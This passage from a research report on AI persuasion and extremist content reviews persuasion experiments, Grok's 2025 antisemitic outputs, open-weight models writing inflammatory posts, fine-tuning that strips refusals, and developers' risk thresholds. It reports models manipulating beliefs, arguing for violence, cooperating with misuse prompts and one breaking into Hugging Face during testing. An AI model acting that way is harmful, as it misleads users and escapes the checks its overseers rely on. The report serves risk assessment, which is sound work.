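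The models also persuaded people to act, at least when the action was a small donation to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on beliefs was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation. A recruiter would therefore probably need repeated contact to maintain a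 larger change, which a model can supply cheaply if the person keeps replying.

### Radicalising simulated people

No published experiment appears to measure how AI-written extremist messages change people's views. The closest substitute, *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated people. The researchers created 3,309 characters from real respondents' answers to an American social survey. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played each character, and a second copy of it tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about opponents, how much time and money it would commit, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war.

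All these measures rose compared with neutral conversations, though support for violent protest rose only slightly when the character had called the belief unimportant. The effects were larger when the second model reinforced a belief that already mattered to the character. Of the eight tactics tested on important beliefs, criticising opponents produced the strongest commitment to violence.

The beliefs were mostly harmless, such as that spending time outdoors improves well-being. Few people would go to war over such a belief, so the result may reflect a small model's tendency to play along with a conversation more than it reflects human psychology. The researchers considered this possibility and found that related beliefs also became more extreme, while unimportant ones stayed fairly stable. But a model playing a role could produce the same pattern, since a consistent character would hold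 related views. The experiment suggests hypotheses to test on people, in particular that reinforcing people's beliefs is more dangerous than converting them, but it can't be used to estimate how many people a model could radicalise.

### How far the results carry over

Extremist content would probably have smaller effects than these experiments found. Most people already have a strong moral objection to political violence, whereas few have a firm view on an unfamiliar investment fund. People who join a violent movement can lose their friends, job and freedom, while participants were asked for a signature or a small sum. Participants were also paid to read and reply for several minutes, whereas people outside an experiment can stop at any time.

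However, models can persuade people who initially disagree, not just reinforce the views people already hold. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of those who opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. These were mainstream policies that a reasonable person could support, so the figure doesn't show that people would give up an objection to killing as easily.

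Other differences could make the effects larger in real recruitment. People who seek out extremist forums often already share some of the movement's grievances, and a recruiter can ignore everyone else. Some have nobody to challenge what they read. Contact can last for months, and the movement can also offer friendships and a sense of purpose, which participants in these experiments did not get. The experiments also lacked events such as a riot or a terrorist attack, which can suddenly make a message more convincing.

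The average effect may be the wrong quantity to measure, because a few people can commit a great deal of violence. Suppose a million people read a model's posts and their average support for violence rises by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved by 0.1 points, which might do little harm, or 1,000 people may have moved from complete rejection to complete support while nobody else moved. If researchers had first tested the posts on 600 randomly chosen readers from this group, their sample would more likely than not have included none of those 1,000.

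For these reasons, no defensible formula converts a 13-point shift on a policy or a conspiracy theory into a number of recruits. The experiments can still inform a risk class, because they show that current models can change beliefs, including false ones, on contested topics, and can do so better than skilled people when both communicate by text. A developer who claims that the same model would be unpersuasive on extremist topics would need evidence for that difference.

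### Closer tests that remain ethical

Researchers could make the topics more like extremism without promoting a real movement or targeting a real minority. They could invent a country with two rival groups, have a model argue, as extremists do, that one threatens the other, and measure volunteers' hostility towards the supposed threat. Volunteers would care less about an invented group than about their own, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect. Repeating it with several levels of hostility would at least indicate whether models become less persuasive as the demands become more extreme.

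Researchers can also measure support for violence while trying to reduce it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Half the participants discussed their conspiracy beliefs with an AI, while the others read static information or chatted about something irrelevant. All then answered four questions about support for political violence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. If a conversation lowers support for violence, then a short exchange can change that attitude. Researchers could not assume that a conversation would raise support as easily, because Costello and colleagues found that arguments against conspiracy theories produced very large changes more often than arguments for them.

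The effects of long contact and vulnerability are easier to study on harmless topics. A researcher could have volunteers talk to a model about a local planning dispute every few days for two months, then measure whether changes in their views accumulate and how quickly they fade. The researcher could also measure the volunteers' loneliness, anger at institutions and trust in AI beforehand. If lonely volunteers changed their views twice as much as others, a developer would have reason to think that the average result understates the risk from extremist content.

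Volunteers also need protection, and some protections change the result. After a model had misled participants, Costello and colleagues told them so and corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below where it started. This is a good example for other studies, although researchers should contact participants again later to check that the correction has lasted. Warning people beforehand is more awkward, because it may make them resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants received a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. As the title indicates, the warnings offered some protection. Researchers could use this method to measure how much a warning reduces persuasion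 on a harmless topic, then allow for that reduction when interpreting studies that ethically require a full warning.

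## Misuse seen after release, and models altered after release

Once a model is public, researchers can study what extremists make with it and post for their real audience, which no experiment can reproduce. The record of this material begins in about 2023 and contains many examples of AI-made propaganda, but very little evidence that it persuaded anyone.

### What extremists have made

Tech Against Terrorism examined 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces. It concluded that extremists mainly use AI tools to supplement and speed up human work. This resembles the workflow that Baele's team tested, in which a model drafts and a person edits.

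Islamic State supporters' use of generative AI is one of the better-documented cases of misuse. Broekaert and Clarke followed the group's official outlets and its supporters' channels in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, and found that the supporters experimented first. In 2023 supporters began adding AI-generated images to their messages, and that August an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. The video started an argument about whether Islam permits such tools, and later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on creating lifelike beings. Supporters also used chatbots to translate texts.

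Official encouragement came later, in June 2025, when the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty. It then withdrew that description as a mistake. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's technical advice shallow.

Wells (2025) writes in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that AI-generated propaganda has been more common on the far right. He describes anti-immigration images and videos in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. But he cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities in which AI content appeared in only about 2 per cent of posts on X between January and May 2025. He describes adoption as slow and piecemeal, and notes that the AI newsreader never became a standard method.

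Newer material suggests production has continued to spread. *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, describes young jihadist supporters making cheap AI cartoons and memes. La Tercera's *Slop Jihad* reports that ISD researcher Moustafa Ayad found 150 such clips from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. Ayad believes the trend is still growing, but a single count cannot show growth.

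Specialists disagree about how common jihadist use of generative AI is. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) cites an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadis do not appear to be using it at present. The disagreement may partly depend on whether one counts only the organisations or also supporters who make memes.

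### Views are not converts

The TikTok clips averaged about 36,000 views each. A view count does not distinguish a new sympathiser from someone who scrolled past, watched in disgust or already supported the group. CREST reports view counts for posts made after the 2024 knife attack in Southport, England. One post with an AI-made image received about 900,000 views, and AI-generated protest posters from a new TikTok account received 57,000. Tech Against Terrorism linked the spread of the posters to coordinated bots, so some of those views may not have come from people.

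Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought extremists larger audiences, more recruits or more people moving towards violence. Wells likewise found little sign that AI-made propaganda resonated more with its audience. Broekaert and Clarke add that a handful of extra supporters could still lead to deaths, and an increase that small would be almost impossible to detect in public data.

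Glazzard and colleagues give several reasons to expect small effects. People filter messages through their existing beliefs and relationships. They also have limited attention, and everyone else, including those who campaign against extremism, can produce more content too. A movement may lose legitimacy if its supporters think a machine wrote its message. Ayad's observations partly support this last point. Some established jihadist supporters doubt that the makers of the cartoons are true believers, though some accounts that used to share official propaganda now repost the clips.

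These arguments are more convincing for posts and videos than for long conversations. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models changed people's views by responding to them at length. Extremists' use of chatbots for that purpose is much less well documented than their images and videos.

### Google's 258 user reports

Companies that host models could provide better evidence, because they can see requests as well as published results. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained one of the few public figures by using its legal powers to question Google about terrorist and violent extremist material. Google said it had received 258 user reports about Gemini between 1 April 2023 and 29 February 2024.

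When eSafety published the figure in March 2025, it wrongly described all 258 as reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or extremist material. After Google asked for a correction, eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) explained that Google had reviewed the reports under its policies on dangerous content, which cover more than extremism. eSafety also states that Google could not say how many reports it had confirmed as containing such material.

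The number is therefore not a usable estimate of extremist use. The 258 reports might all have concerned something else, or they might cover only a small fraction of the extremist material Gemini produced, because a person who asks for propaganda and receives it has no reason to report it. A useful disclosure would give the number of confirmed cases, the total number of conversations, and the number of cases the company's own monitoring found without a user report.

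A company may identify a dangerous user without outsiders learning of it at the time. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI failed to act appropriately on flagged chat logs from the perpetrator of the 2026 Tumbler Ridge school shooting. That case concerns a company's response to a warning sign rather than propaganda, but it illustrates how much relevant evidence is in private records.

### What monitoring can miss

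Researchers who monitor public channels see only what extremists choose to publish. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said the group had used AI in its operations since 2023. Such accounts are hard to verify, and using AI in operations is a separate risk from using it to persuade. Still, the interviews suggest that a group can use AI for years in ways that a study of its propaganda would not detect. Private recruitment conversations would be just as hard to detect.

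Attribution is also uncertain. The Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), a monitoring report from Germany, refers to images "presumed" to be AI-made. Text is harder to attribute, because a person can edit a model's draft until no obvious sign remains. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage from the Islamic State magazine through a detection tool, which classified it as entirely AI-generated, but such tools make mistakes. Even a correct result would not identify which model wrote the passage, which a developer needs to know before revising its own model's risk class.

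The lack of a comparison group is a deeper problem. If an extremist channel gains followers after it starts using AI, the cause may be something else, such as a riot. Researchers could compare it with similar channels that don't use AI, but they would still overstate AI's effect if the most energetic propagandists adopt it first.

Wells compares extremists with organised criminals, who have adopted generative AI faster, especially for fraud. Both groups can obtain the same cheap and simple tools, so lack of access is unlikely to explain extremists' slow adoption. Wells acknowledges that the comparison is inexact because criminals have fewer ideological objections. The low level of misuse so far may therefore reflect extremists' choices more than developers' safeguards, and those choices could change.

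Observed misuse is more useful for deciding what to test. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that safety measures should better match how extremists use AI in practice. For example, Islamic State supporters use chatbots for translation, but OpenAI's policies permit the translation of otherwise disallowed text, so a standard compliance test could count this extremist use as acceptable behaviour. A developer could instead measure translation separately, including how well the model preserves a text's persuasive force.

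### Grok in July 2025

A hosted model can also produce extremist content because its operator has changed the product. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies.

xAI's account, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports it, begins at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to code that fed into the chatbot accidentally brought back old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt.

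xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This may be true of the trigger, but the model still had to respond to the instructions by writing antisemitic text, and a model with stronger refusals might not have done so. Musk himself pointed to the model a few days later. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

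xAI could separate the two causes by giving the same extremist posts to Grok and to several other models, first with the old instructions and then with the new ones. If every model produced antisemitic replies under the old instructions, the instructions would be the main cause. If only Grok did, its training would share the blame.

A release test that used the intended instructions could easily have missed the problem. Testers would have been more likely to find it if they had varied the system prompt, included instructions to match a user's tone, and given the model extremist posts to answer. Such a test estimates how much the product's safety depends on its instructions, so it can reveal a weakness before anyone makes the mistake that exposes it.

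xAI could also have run a short test on the complete product before the July update went live. If the update had caused extremist replies to 5 per cent of hostile posts, a test with 100 independent posts would have caught at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If the rate had been one in 10,000, the same test would have had only a 1 per cent chance of catching it. The published accounts do not give the real rate.

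Two months earlier, Grok's output had already included Holocaust denial and repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. A hosted product's risk class should therefore lapse when the operator substantially changes its instructions, even if the model stays the same.

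### The opinions open-weight models will express

Anyone using an open-weight model can choose its instructions. In *How Far Will They Go?*, Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) measured the range of political opinion that 31 such models would express without special effort to overcome refusals. They wrote 90 opinion statements, nine on each of ten topics such as immigration, taxation and gun policy. Each set of nine ran from extreme left to extreme right, with two deliberately inflammatory positions at each end and five more mainstream ones between.

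Each model wrote 900 short, engaging social media posts, ten for each statement. A judge model scored each post from 0 to 9 for how closely it matched the assigned opinion, giving 0 to refusals and irrelevant posts. The researchers divided the scores by 9 and averaged them, so a model that expressed every opinion perfectly would score 1.

The average score was 0.853. Because only four of the nine positions are extreme, the overall score also sets a minimum for how well a model expressed those. Even if it scored a perfect 1 on all five mainstream positions, its average on the extreme ones must be at least

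(9 × overall score − 5) / 4.

The table applies this formula to some of the results:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall score | Minimum average on extreme positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 34 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
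| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The highest scorers therefore wrote nearly all the extreme posts as asked. Model size did not reliably predict willingness. The larger Qwen3.5 models scored lower than the smallest ones, while the Falcon models scored highly at almost every size. In 29 of the 31 models, posts matched left-wing positions more closely than right-wing ones, especially on immigration and on LGBTQ+ and gender rights, so a test that used only left-wing or only right-wing prompts could misjudge a model's overall willingness.

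Refusals and incompetent posts both receive 0, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model has good safeguards. The researchers turned off reasoning in every model that offered it, and Gemini 3 Pro's results on persuasion attempts show how much that setting can matter. The judge agreed well with the human consensus on 210 posts (Cohen's kappa of 0.795), but the human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

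The study is about political opinion, and an extreme position on taxation is not necessarily extremist content. The scores also measure how closely a post matched the assigned opinion, not whether it would persuade a reader. The results do show that many downloadable models will write inflammatory political posts on request, even without being altered.

### How long refusals last

Some open-weight models refuse more often than others, but refusal training gives little protection once people can experiment with the weights in private. In *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, Münker and Sartori used adversarial prompts to collect 100 texts from each of seven unaltered models, then scored the texts from 0 to 1 with a hate-speech classifier. Gemma 2 27B averaged 0.691 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.377, while the other five ranged from 0.162 to 0.289. Many mildly suspicious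 texts could produce an average of 0.377, so that figure does not mean that 37.7 per cent of the texts were hateful. The researchers also read the outputs and found coherent antisemitic arguments in an academic style, some of which presented known Holocaust deniers as scholars.

Users can also change the model itself. Münker and Sartori cite earlier work in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model at very low cost. Altering parameters was the most effective attack that Pandey and colleagues tried. Safeguards can even weaken by accident. In XGUARD, an attempt to make Llama 2 safer raised its compliance rate.

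*Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, gives vulnerability scores from 5.75 to 80 per cent in tests that included altered open-source models. A propagandist doesn't need the skill to alter a model, because other people have already published altered versions. Ruiz and colleagues excluded these versions from their study, so their results probably understate what a propagandist looking for a compliant model can find.

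There is still little evidence that extremists use altered models for propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing locally run models on the group's main chat server in 2026. One liked that he could ask questions without a company reporting him to the authorities, and another said he had used such a model to write code. These comments show interest and some experimentation. If use grows, it will be especially hard to observe because a model running on someone's own computer sends the developer no record of the conversation.

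### Which version the class describes

A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights therefore needs at least two risk classes. Safeguards can lower the class for the hosted product, but the class for the weights should be based on tests of a version without refusals, even if the hosted product rarely complies with requests for extremist content.

A model's test results also no longer describe it once a customer has retrained it on the provider's servers. Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards this way, using OpenAI's servers. The provider can still monitor a customised model and shut it down, so its residual risk may be lower than that of a model with published weights.

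A mistaken risk class is also harder to correct once a model's weights are published. xAI was able to disable Grok after 16 hours and change its instructions. A developer that discovers a similar fault in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

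## How developers set thresholds

Developers have two main ways to turn evidence about persuasive extremist content into a release decision. They can set a capability threshold for persuasion or manipulation in general and require extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. They can also write a content policy that forbids extremist material and treat each forbidden output as a safeguard failure to fix.

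A manipulation threshold depends mainly on evidence of efficacy, and a content policy on evidence of propensity, which is far cheaper to collect.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The current definition is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and says it may change the definition substantially.

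The framework's wording fits a chatbot that talks to a potential recruit for weeks, but it is a poor fit for a leaflet that someone generates and posts elsewhere, because the leaflet's readers never interact with the model. The model must also change behaviour, not just beliefs, so one that made people more sympathetic to a violent movement without affecting what they did would not meet the threshold. The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or give a number of deaths that would count as severe, so an outsider can't work out how persuasive a model would have to be.

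### From early warning to release

Google's process for a new frontier model has six steps:

1. Staff describe scenarios in which the model could contribute to severe harm.
2. Before the first external release, they run "early warning evaluations", which test the capabilities that those scenarios require.
3. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the CCL so that a later version does not reach the CCL unnoticed between assessments.
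4. If the model reaches the alert threshold, they judge how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan.
5. If it reaches the CCL, they add safeguards, estimate the residual risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. An internal governance body reviews the safety case and decides whether to allow the release.

A model that reaches no CCL doesn't need a safety case. Google considers its risk acceptable on the grounds that it lacks the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. (Some other risks also have a lower level, which triggers a lighter review.)

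A model that reaches an alert threshold can still be released. According to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google then tested it on 13 more realistic challenges, and it completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) and released it with safeguards. There is no obvious equivalent of the second test for manipulation, because a more realistic test would involve trying to radicalise volunteers.

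When a model reaches an alert threshold but its capabilities remain far from the critical capability level (CCL), Google may also move the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. But Google has not published its alert threshold for manipulation, so outsiders could not tell whether it moved the threshold for that reason or for convenience.

If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it applies safeguards as though the model had. A manipulation trial with wide confidence intervals should therefore count against release without safeguards, even if it finds no statistically significant increase in persuasiveness.

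In its safety case, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may decide that its own release adds little risk. A propagandist whom Gemini refuses can use another model, but the comparison has to cover how persuasive that model's output is as well as whether it complies. Ruiz and colleagues did not test whether the posts from open-weight models persuaded anyone. If every developer relied on this argument, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

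Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier case for release. An update that made a model more willing to argue for violence, but no better at it, would not meet that test. Kowal and colleagues saw this kind of change in Gemini 2.5, where the attempt rate jumped between two versions.

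### No lower level for manipulation

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that could evade human control. It has not set one for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it says it may add more.

This omission matters for extremist content because the most plausible harm may be a handful of extra attackers rather than a mass movement. If a model persuaded one in every 100,000 people it talked to that violence was justified, and a few of those people attacked someone, Google could reasonably regard the harm as significant but not severe. A biological weapons risk of that size could trigger safeguards and a residual risk assessment at the tracked level, but the framework would require neither for manipulation, which would be handled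 under Google's ordinary content policies.

Google also recommends weaker protection against theft for a model at the manipulation CCL than for one that could greatly speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This argument is more convincing for a disinformation campaign, which journalists can expose, than for private conversations with isolated people.

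### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI once had a similar threshold. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it graded four categories of risk on a scale from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that it could continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below after safeguards. Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model rated medium for persuasion, but could only develop, not release, one rated high.

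OpenAI removed its persuasion category on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

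The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for a tracked risk. The announcement does not say which of them persuasion failed, but they are easy to apply to extremist persuasion:

- Plausible: there must be a causal path to severe harm. A path from long conversations with a chatbot to a terrorist attack is easy to describe.
- Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for that harm. This is hard to satisfy, because researchers can't ethically test extremist persuasion on volunteers.
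- Severe: OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A lone attacker would almost never cause that much harm, though a campaign that helped to start a civil war could.
- Net new: the outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost and for the same kind of group. Extremists could already write leaflets then, but a small cell could not hold thousands of long private conversations at once.
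- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm must arrive at once or be impossible to remedy. People can answer propaganda and leave movements, but nobody can reverse a killing.

Measurability and severity are the hardest criteria for extremist persuasion to meet. A risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small, however. OpenAI has a second list, of "research categories", partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, but persuasion is not on that list either.

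Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected to this double omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the persuasion category a strength of the original framework and said that similar frameworks at other companies lacked one. He thought OpenAI saw the dangers of persuasion as "mundane and reversible", and argued that they may not stay that way as models improve. Google, another large developer, did think a manipulation threshold was worth attempting and introduced its CCL a few months later.

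Goldman and Kahn reported other reactions. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other policy institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people with little understanding of AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop tracking a risk just as their models came close to posing it.

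A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with it. His point about measurement is sound, and the weaknesses of existing human experiments support it, but it is a better argument against setting a precise threshold than against assessing persuasive capability at all before release.

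Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism was not about persuasion, but it matters for extremism because Kowal and colleagues later used fine-tuning to make GPT-4o argue for nearly every harmful act in their test.

### OpenAI's current position

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, including its use in influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. For the other three risks, OpenAI describes capability tiers and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

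This document has a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of severe harm includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Counting harm by incident works better for bombs than for propaganda, which can contribute to many separate attacks. If a model helped to radicalise ten people and each killed eight others in a separate attack, 80 people would die, but no single incident would exceed the 50-death threshold.

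OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand. This makes some sense for influence operations, because one post from a covert campaign may look like ordinary political speech, while a provider can see that 200 accounts are requesting variations of it. The argument is weaker for a single user who works slowly and privately, and fails for open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor. Monitoring also starts only once people can misuse the model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes sandboxing (isolating a model during research), blocking safeguards and monitoring as successive layers of protection.

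METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer, so it is not any company's policy. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which leaves out an isolated person groomed by a recruiter. Under the template, developers define tiers for every risk they select, with at least one tier beyond what their models can currently do. A developer that selected harmful manipulation would therefore have to describe a dangerously persuasive model in advance, even if no current model came close.

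Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Neither event involved persuasion, so they give no particular reason to expect the persuasion category to return. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet.

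### Extremism as a safeguard failure

OpenAI has no persuasion threshold and relies instead on rules about content and use. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "red line" that its models should never facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as acts of violence. The rule applies regardless of how persuasive the model is, but it leaves some cases open. A recruitment post for a violent group plausibly facilitates violence, but an admiring profile of the group's leader may not.

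OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. The red lines did not change, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A written rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do, and the extremism scores in OpenAI's system cards are a better guide.

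Anthropic's published extremism results also concern safeguards. For example, its fiction test of Claude Opus 4.7 did not measure whether the recruitment scenes would persuade a reader. Developers can learn what to repair from a safeguard failure, but unless they have set a limit beforehand, they cannot tell from the failure alone whether it is bad enough to delay a release.

### xAI's manipulation test

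xAI reports both kinds of evidence in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). To measure manipulation, it used MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed. One model has to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word or has not said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13 per cent for the older Grok 4. Because MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test, xAI concluded that a model which does badly on it does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

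This reasoning assumes that a model must be good at the game to be good at persuading people. The results of Costello and colleagues are strong evidence against that. Grok 4 won 13 per cent of its games, yet it raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20.9 points. Tricking a small model into saying a word evidently has little to do with persuading a person. xAI does not state in the card what win rate would trigger safeguards or how many games it played. If it played 100 games with each model, the fall from 13 to 8 per cent could easily be chance.

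xAI sent the model several thousand requests in six languages, all of which violated its safety policy. The violation rate was 0.00, rising to 0.01 when users tried to get around the model's refusals. Rounding could hide some failures, since 14 violations in 3,000 requests would appear as 0.00. The model card has no separate result for extremism.

A more worrying result in the same card comes from an automated audit with a system prompt that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. Operator instructions also triggered Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and testers use them to get a model to argue for violence in the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The 32 per cent figure is therefore probably more informative about extremist persuasion than the near-zero rate of refusal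 failures or the score on the word game.

### Two verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when its manipulation CCL had the same wording as it does now. It relied mainly on its human trial rather than its test of how often the model used manipulative techniques, because the CCL concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve. Based on that trial, Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL and approved its release.

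FAR.AI later found that the model, at its low reasoning setting, tried to persuade on about 90 per cent of plainly harmful topics. This need not contradict Google's finding, because FAR.AI counted attempts, which may fail, while Google measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour.

Google's trial also assumed from the start that the model would comply, so learning that it produces arguments for violence when asked does not change the result. But it removes the possible reassurance that the model would refuse when the subject became dangerous.

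FAR.AI's result conflicts more directly with the low rate of overtly harmful responses that Google's outside testers found, since both tests examined what the model will write when asked. But the testers may have used different kinds of requests, and they might not have counted a polite argument for violence as "overtly" harmful. They also tested an earlier version of the model, although Google says its capabilities were not materially different.

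Under Google's framework, only the capability verdict controls the release. The rule for manipulation has roughly this form:

- If the model has not reached the CCL, Google may release it, whatever its attempt rate.
- If the model has reached the CCL, Google may release it only if safeguards make the residual risk acceptable.

The 90 per cent attempt rate that FAR.AI found would therefore not have blocked Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, even if Google had known about it in November. If the model had reached the CCL, the same figure would have counted against its safeguards, because Google lists refusal rates among the evidence that safeguards work. Because the model had not reached the CCL, the finding was a matter for Google's content policies, and the framework report does not give an attempt rate that would delay a release.

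Developers have good reason to check capability first. If a model cannot change anyone's mind, its willingness to argue for murder is distasteful but does little damage, and the developer can focus on greater risks. But this reasoning depends on measuring capability reliably, and Google's measurement came from a small trial on ordinary topics. Costello and colleagues later found that the model could also promote conspiracy theories. Google has not published its threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it would have given such a result.

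A developer could rely less on that measurement by also requiring, before release, that the model not try to persuade on a secret set of topics involving extremist violence. A model could fail this test without anyone having to prove that its arguments work.

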